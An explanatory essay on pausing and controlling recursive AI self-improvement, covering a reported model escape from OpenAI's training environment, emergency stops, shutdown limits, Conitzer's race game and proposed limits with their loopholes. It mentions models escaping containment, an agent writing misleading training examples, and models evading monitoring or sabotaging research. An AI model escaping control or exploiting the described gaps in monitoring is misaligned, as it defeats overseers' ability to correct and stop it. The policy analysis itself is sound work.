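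The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model escaped from its training environment. This time OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. The company already had an emergency stop, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the stop failed.

OpenAI then changed both the environment and the stop. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October, describes a move to an "offline world", in which models train and take tests with no live internet connection. Several layers of isolation separate this environment from everything else, so that one gap should not be enough to let a model out. OpenAI used its strongest models to look for weaknesses, and resumed frontier training with the new defences.

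日本時事新聞 reports that the work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. In other emergencies, a central control cuts off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

The automatic stop may matter more than the 35 seconds, because nobody has to decide to use it. It would have helped in June, when OpenAI's staff saw an alert about their agents and let the test continue. But a company can automate a decision only if it can state the rule in advance. It can write a clear rule for stopping a model that reaches the internet, but not for stopping one whose successor has slightly different goals, because no instrument measures that difference.

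If 1,200 agents, about the number involved in the Hugging Face incident, each took one action every five seconds, they would still take 8,400 more actions in the 35 seconds before the output stopped. The control also cannot undo actions already taken, such as sending a message.

Some faults in self-modification develop far more slowly, and old versions and good records help more against them than a fast switch. If the payroll agent wrote misleading training examples in March and the company noticed in June, stopping the agent in half a minute would hardly help. The company would need the weights from before March and a record of every later model trained on those examples.

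Another limit of the offline environment is that it covers only the research stage. A model that helps build its successor is likely to do much of that work during internal deployment, when it can reach the internet.

### Can people always switch it off?

Optimists reply that people own the machines AI runs on. Tao argues that even a superintelligence would be software running on chips and electricity that people provide. Unlike a human brain, which comes with its own body, an AI system has no natural control over its hardware, and it can act on the physical world only through equipment that takes digital commands. Tao therefore recommends keeping the power switches for AI chips at least partly manual, so that no software can operate them alone.

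In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power. They argue that people can limit its power with ordinary engineering methods, such as fail-safes and narrow permissions, even as it becomes more capable.

This argument is strong for a large model in one company's data centre, because such a model needs many expensive chips and somebody pays for its electricity. Neither Löb's theorem nor the halting problem prevents anyone from cutting the power. OpenAI's pauses also support the argument, since the company stopped its most capable models and later restarted them.

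Shutdown is a weaker form of control over systems that can run in many places, because nobody can switch off a copy without knowing where it is. Tao, comparing people with AI, writes that an AI system's life ends only when someone erases all its copies. In Palisade's experiment, a working copy of a small open-weight model needed only one data-centre chip.

A switch also does nothing until someone notices a fault and decides to use it. Suppose people detect 80% of dangerous faults and decide to stop the system in 70% of those cases. Even a switch that never fails would then stop the system in only 56% of dangerous cases. Better monitoring and clearer rules about when to use the switch can raise that figure, though monitoring gets harder as systems change faster.

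Past experience with ordinary software offers limited reassurance. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that people run billions of programs without proof that they are safe, and that this has not led to disaster. They doubt that this record is good evidence about a superintelligence, partly because systems that learn are harder to predict. A good record is useful evidence about a conventional payroll program because the program works the same way until someone changes it. It is weaker evidence about an agent that retrains itself every night, since part of the record comes from earlier versions of the agent.

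Willingness may be the harder condition to meet. Tao concedes that so many people use AI, for such different reasons, that it would be extremely hard to enforce the controls everywhere, especially as AI becomes more persuasive. Dependence on a system also makes people reluctant to stop it. In the payroll agent's first month, the company can switch it off and go back to its old methods. Three years later, the staff who knew those methods may have left, and switching the agent off the day before payday would leave thousands of people without wages. The engineers could still switch it off, but they would want to be very sure first. The company could make a shutdown less disruptive by running one payroll each quarter without the agent.

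## Would competing developers stop at the line?

So far, developers have stopped on their own only for days or weeks. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have each proposed that the leading companies slow down together, but by early December 2026 the companies had not agreed on a limit or a way to check compliance. Whether a developer gains by stopping depends on how dangerous self-improvement is and whether a rival's project would put everybody at the same risk anyway.

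### Two players and one button

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, analysed this choice in November 2026 in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* Two players, companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player that starts gets a benefit of 1, and its rival gets none. Each project causes expected damage *r*, which both players suffer equally. Expected damage is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so *r* = 3/4 could mean a 7.5% chance of losing ten times the benefit.

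If the risks of two projects add up, the payoffs to A and B, in that order, are:

| | B starts | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | 1 − 2*r*, 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r*, −*r* |
| A refrains | −*r*, 1 − *r* | 0, 0 |

Suppose *r* is 3/4. If B starts, A gets −1/2 by starting too and −3/4 by refraining. If B refrains, A gets 1/4 by starting and 0 by refraining. A does better by starting in both cases, and so does B. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both start and each loses 1/2, although neither would have lost anything if both had refrained.

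The dilemma disappears if *r* is much lower or higher. If *r* is 1/4, both players start and both gain. If *r* is 3/2, a player loses by starting, so even a selfish player refrains.

The result also depends on whether the risks add up. If either all such projects are safe or all are disastrous, and nobody knows which, a second project adds no risk. At *r* = 3/2, each player wants to refrain as long as the other does. But if B has already started, A loses 3/2 by refraining and only 1/2 by joining in. Conitzer compares the players to neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but someone whose neighbour has already lit some might as well light some too. He finds it odd that people would end up in that position, and suggests they might do so out of habit, after years of lighting candles too small to start a fire.

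Conitzer expects the truth to lie between these extremes. The same arithmetic gives the ranges of *r* for each outcome, including a middle case in which a second project adds half as much risk as the first:

| Risk added by a second project | Both start and gain | Both start and lose (Prisoner's Dilemma) | Each does what the other does | Both refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the first | Below 1/2 | 1/2 to 1 | Never | Above 1 |
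| Half as much | Below 2/3 | 2/3 to 1 | 1 to 2 | Above 2 |
| None | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 | Never |

These outcomes need different agreements. If each player wants to match the other, good evidence that a rival has stopped is enough, because nobody wants to start first. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by cheating, so an agreement also needs penalties. At *r* = 3/4, a player that starts in secret gains 1/4. If inspectors catch half of all secret projects, the penalty must exceed 1/2 to deter cheating.

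The game leaves out the harm a rival's success might do. If that harm were 0.6, as it might be between countries that fear each other's armies, two players who both started at *r* = 1/4 would each end up with −0.1. A serious rivalry can therefore create the dilemma even when the technology itself is fairly safe.

The game also assumes that both players agree on *r*. At an October 2026 event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, Conitzer joined a group that tried to list the conditions under which starting would make sense. Their suggestions ranged from fixing weak cybersecurity to ensuring that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer concluded that the participants had very different outcomes in mind.

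### Offers to slow down together

The idea of a joint halt is older than automated research. *Coordinated Pausing* examined how developers could pause together if one of them found that a model had sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic revived the idea in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*. In the passage that Scientific American quotes, Anthropic asks only for "the option to slow or temporarily pause", though Fortune (2026) described the company as urging an industrywide pause. Anthropic expected to use that option if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to a passage in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*. A verification system would have to show that developers around the world had stopped and that nobody was secretly using the slowdown to get ahead. An offer like this can work if all the developers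 would rather refrain together, but if each waits for proof that the others have stopped, none will stop first.

In July, employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,200 people had signed the statement by 29 July (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It asked for the means to slow down but did not propose a particular limit.

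Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September with a plan in three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and training as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

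Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He warns that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support. Competition law generally prohibits rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

Bodkin and colleagues describe Amodei's limits as capability checkpoints. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had, but Amodei does not want training to halt. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. With today's models, he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei followed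 this in November with principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

### Compute shares and a nine-month delay

A group of AI forecasters spent about a week after the employees' statement working out what the US government could actually require. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes four rules:

- **Pause:** companies use all their compute to serve outside customers, which leaves none for training.
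- **Compute shares:** at least 70% of compute serves outside customers and 25% goes to safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable.
- **Delay:** only models that finished training at least nine months earlier may do AI research.
- **Risk limit:** independent assessors estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company has to keep it below a ceiling, such as 1% a month.

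The plan treats the pause as a temporary measure. Companies would have to set aside a share of their computing power for safety research and publish nearly all of that research. A company that secretly used its safety share to improve its models would make discoveries that its rivals could copy. The forecasters suggest starting with a safety share of about 5% to find out how much can be published without making the research less useful.

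In December 2026, the delay would let Anthropic's researchers use Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, but not Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Developers would normally release a model to the public before using it to help build its successor, and a model capable of sabotaging research would get the opportunity later. Developers would lose little from the delay if progress is slow. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself could therefore accept it without changing their minds, which is useful when the players disagree about *r*.

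The risk limit comes closest to what people care about, but the example shows how much danger the forecasters think is unavoidable. If the risks are independent, three companies at 1% a month each would reach a combined 40% chance of catastrophe in about 17 months and 66% in three years. The forecasters call this enormously high. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The forecasters would still accept the limit because full-speed development in the example carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover.

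They want strong limits in place by the time companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Their median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether strong limits would be worthwhile now.

### A limit on how well a model predicts text

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they do not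 specify that limit, an inspector or a penalty.

Their suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of a text. It is calculated from the pretraining loss, *L*:

*L* = −average of log(*p*), and perplexity = *e*<sup>*L*</sup>

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if choosing between eight equally likely options.

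OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure eight days earlier and published the scores of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the loss in these scores fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Perplexity was therefore falling by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14% a year.

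A limit on perplexity would account for better training algorithms, which a limit on compute would not. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason. But OpenAI calculated its perplexity scores on text from its own private codebase. To adopt a common limit, developers would need a shared test text that none of them had used in training.

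Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He also raised three objections, which 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports with his figures:

- Loss misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.
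- A developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, at almost no cost.
- A limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

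These are good reasons not to rely on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed using other measurements with it. Kaplan would add a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last is most directly related to the danger and is the hardest to measure, as the wide range of METR's estimates for Anthropic shows. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also wants people to watch how much development work AI does and whether monitoring is improving.

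### What could an inspector see?

Chips and electricity are the easiest things to check. Keep the Future Human gives the example of a cap of 10<sup>27</sup> operations per training run. A run of that size would take 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips about ten months. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw 70 megawatts, which is difficult to hide from a power company.

But the training run that matters may be one an inspector can't see. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year each took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, often far fewer. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Even a perfectly enforced cap would not have stopped any of them.

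Better algorithms are much harder to inspect, because an important idea may fit on a single page and researchers can work on it while the training chips are idle. If software kept improving 2.5-fold a year during a two-year halt, the first training run after the halt would achieve as much as a run six times as large would have achieved before it. The AI Futures Project concedes that companies could also stockpile training data, and warns that the unused chips could make progress very fast once an international agreement ended.

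Each kind of limit requires different evidence and has its own loopholes:

| Limit | What an inspector would check | What could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chips, power and running time | Better algorithms, and agents that improve their scaffolds |
| Compute shares | What each group of chips is doing | Training data that an outside customer makes and sends back |
| Nine-month delay | Which models the agents use, and for what | Research that agents do under another label |
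| Perplexity | Scores on a common text | Gains from reinforcement learning, and scores made to look worse |
| Monthly risk | The company's plans, models and safeguards | Dangers that the assessors misjudge |

The delay depends on inspecting the work done inside companies. An auditor must tell whether an agent editing code is doing AI research or something else, such as repairing payroll software. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this with practice. It is more doubtful that a regulator could separate safety research from capabilities research, because most projects will probably combine them.

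Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verification because they could read the agents' logs and talk to the staff. But a rival company also has to believe what the evaluators report, and redactions like those in METR's assessment of Anthropic make that hard. As a partial solution, AI Futures Project suggests using AI auditors whose memories can be erased after they have checked a company's secrets. People would still have to trust the auditors' verdict and the software that produced it.

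Checking another country is harder still, because a government could tamper with the equipment or keep chips at secret sites. AI Futures Project calls these hidden chips "dark compute" and wants work to begin now on devices that monitor the traffic between chips.

### Who would gain from a slowdown?

Some critics think the warnings mainly help the companies that issue them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic on X of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, for example by making compliance too expensive for small competitors. Fortune noted that Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public when it made its June proposal. In April 2026 Fortune reported that Brockman was the biggest donor to Leading the Future,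 a political fund that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a version of this argument that does not depend on anyone being insincere. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it down, and Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself.

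Amodei replies that Anthropic has called for regulation even when this led to accusations of hype and regulatory capture. Conitzer doubts that any company would advertise how much damage its product can do. This argument is less convincing when investors can learn from the same warning how powerful the product is. OpenAI has better evidence of sincerity, since it stopped its most capable training runs in September at what it calls "a real competitive cost", and competitors could see from its perplexity scores where it stood.

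Asking which companies each rule would hurt is more useful than asking about their motives. A freeze at today's level would protect whichever company is ahead. The nine-month delay would most hurt the company with the best unreleased models. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has an unreleased model from November that is considerably more capable than Fable 5.2. If Anthropic supported the delay, self-interest would be a weak explanation. Its promise to admit evaluators is a smaller sacrifice because it does not require the company to slow down.

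Another worry is that a pause would help rivals who ignored it, especially in China. AI Futures Project estimates that American companies lead Chinese ones by four to eight months. It expects China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from learning from American models and methods. The United States could use that year and speed up again if China came close. Going at full speed might not preserve the lead either, since American companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by a government.

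On these figures, the United States could slow down alone for about a year, but a longer halt would need China's agreement. The year is the forecasters' own estimate, and if it is six months too high, the United States would have only half as long. In its September policy essay, OpenAI says that models from around the world, including ones anyone can download, will increasingly approach today's frontier, and it gives this as a reason for shared standards on when to slow or stop.

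The people who warn about the technology are still building it. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) answers that the risks depend on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their models. He argues that when many companies and countries can build powerful AI, it matters a great deal who does so and how.

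The strength of this answer depends on the same assumption as Conitzer's game. If all such projects are equally safe or equally disastrous, a careful developer that joins the race adds no danger. If each project adds its own risk, a careful developer still makes the world less safe, unless its example or research makes its rivals safer by enough to offset the risk it adds. Amodei hopes for this effect, which he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic's embedded evaluators will be an early test of whether rivals copy a burdensome precaution.
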